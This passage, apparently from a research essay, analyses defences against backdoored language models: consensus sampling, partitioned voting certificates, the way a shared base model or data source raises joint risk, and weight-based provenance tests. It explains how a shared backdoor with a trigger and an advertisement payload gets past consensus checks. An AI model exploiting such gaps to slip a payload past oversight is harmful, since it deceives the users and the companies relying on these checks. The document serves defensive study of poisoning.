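Suppose the main model has a backdoor whose payload is the five trigger tokens followed by the 20-token advertisement, and it writes this whole text with probability near 1. A clean guide gives the trigger a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ and the advertisement 10⁻⁶⁰, so the gap between the models is about 282 bits. At the earlier setting of 5.35 bits per token, the allowance for 25 tokens is 134 bits, so the software rejects the text. A guide with the same backdoor also gives the trigger a low probability, but it gives the advertisement that follows a probability near 1. The gap falls to 83 bits, and the software accepts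 the text every time.

The theorem still holds here, but its bound for this string is 2¹³⁴ × 10⁻²⁵, which is far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. A company would have to know the trigger to compute the certificate for this exact string and see the problem.

### Three versions of one open model

Consensus sampling fails more simply when the models share a backdoor. Suppose the company compares medical assistants from three suppliers, each of which fine-tuned the same open-weight model. If the original model contained a backdoor that survived each supplier's fine-tuning, all three assistants give payload A, the advertisement, with probability near 1 when the trigger is present. The acceptance ratio is then also near 1, so the system almost certainly returns the advertisement in the first round.

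The company might still find these three assistants attractive because they overlap well and seldom abstain. Kalai and colleagues' image experiment had the same advantage because its two clean sources were the same image model, sampled independently. The third source never overlapped with them, so each round succeeds half the time. In theory, abstention then falls from 50% with one round to about 6% with four, consistent with the low rates in the experiment. Models from unrelated developers would normally abstain more often.

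Some ways of increasing overlap reintroduce a common source, such as Kalai and colleagues' idea of having a single small model write the answers from larger models' hints. A small model may be unlikely to scheme by itself, but an attacker can still backdoor it. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model with 600 million parameters as easily as one with 13 billion.

### Fifty partitions and 250 documents

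Suppose a developer pretrains 50 voting models separately, each on its own partition of the data, and an attacker contributes 250 poisoned documents. If the hash function spreads them at random, each partition gets five on average, and there is about a 72% chance that every partition gets at least one. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers at most 25 changed documents, so it doesn't cover this attack.

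The real outcome could be much better than the certificate guarantees. The proof assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a partition's model, whereas 100 documents failed to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Five per partition would probably have no effect. If every voting model needed about 250, an attacker relying on random assignment would need around 12,500 documents to reach that number in all 50 partitions, though somewhat fewer could give a majority. This is a reason to expect partitioning to help, but it extrapolates from experiments on much larger corpora than a single partition would normally contain.

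### How correlation changes the result

The earlier figure of 0.03%, for at least two backdoors among three models that each have a 1% chance of one, assumes that these chances are independent:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If all three models get their backdoors from the same source, they are either all clean or all backdoored, and the probability is 1%, over 30 times higher.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Let a be the probability that a common source plants a backdoor in all three models, and b the probability that a given model acquires one in some other, independent way. For each model's total risk to stay at 1%, we need 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.01. The probability that at least two models have a backdoor is then

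a + (1 − a) × (3b²(1 − b) + b³)

| Chance of a backdoor from the common source (a) | Chance that at least two models have a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 1% |

A common source that accounts for only a tenth of each model's risk thus quadruples the joint risk. (The joint risk can even reach 1.5% if each pair of models has a source that the third doesn't use.)

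The table still understates the importance of correlation. Unrelated attackers are unlikely to choose the same trigger and payload, so most of the 0.03% in the first row is harmless to consensus sampling. A common source, however, plants the same trigger and payload in every model. The most important quantities for the company are therefore a and the chance that one attacker deliberately targets several developers.

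Adding models does little to reduce a when the models share a source of risk. With five models, s = 3 and an independent 1% risk of a backdoor in each, the chance that at least three have backdoors is about 0.001%. But if all five share a source with a 0.1% chance of planting a backdoor in them, the joint risk is at least 0.1%. That is a million times the ε of 10⁻⁹ that a busy service might need, and running more rounds or lowering s to 1 can't reduce it.

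### Evidence of independence

Zhu and colleagues' tests can reveal some relationships between models from their weights alone. The basic test uses the fact that reordering a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs. If two models began with independent random weights, their units should match no better in the original order than in a shuffled one. If one model derives from the other, or both derive from a third, the units match far better in the original order.

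Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. A second test also works across architectures and withstands some attempts to disguise a copy, but its results don't have the same mathematical guarantee. The company could use these tests to detect that the three suppliers had all fine-tuned the same model.

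Passing the tests is much weaker evidence, however, because "independent" here refers only to the starting weights. Two models count as independent even if they learned from identical data or one learned from the other's answers. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by training two models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data order, and the tests detected no relationship. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents in that dataset could have given both models the same backdoor.

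*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that let a developer check whether another model was trained independently of the developer's own, without access to the other model's weights. The tests require the developer's training data, and either a large amount of text from the other model or the retraining of several models. An outside auditor may be unable to run them, because developers can be reluctant to disclose their training data for legal or commercial reasons.

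The company should therefore ask for test results and for records that name the base weights, the web archives and licensed collections, the models that generated any synthetic text, and the contractors who wrote examples. Two developers could compare cryptographic fingerprints of their documents to measure how much data they share without revealing the text, although an exact comparison would miss slightly different copies of a page. The strongest arrangement would be to pretrain the models separately, from different starting weights and on collections with different origins, with no teacher model in common. A guide trained only on text that the company could show predates the attacker's activity would also be hard to poison.

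Filtering can reduce the risk from sources that developers can't avoid sharing, but it has to be thorough. If an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a web archive, a filter must remove 99% of them to leave only 100, which was too few to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues point out that some poison reads like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect. Some developers have language models rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. If several developers use the same model for rewriting, that model becomes another source they share.
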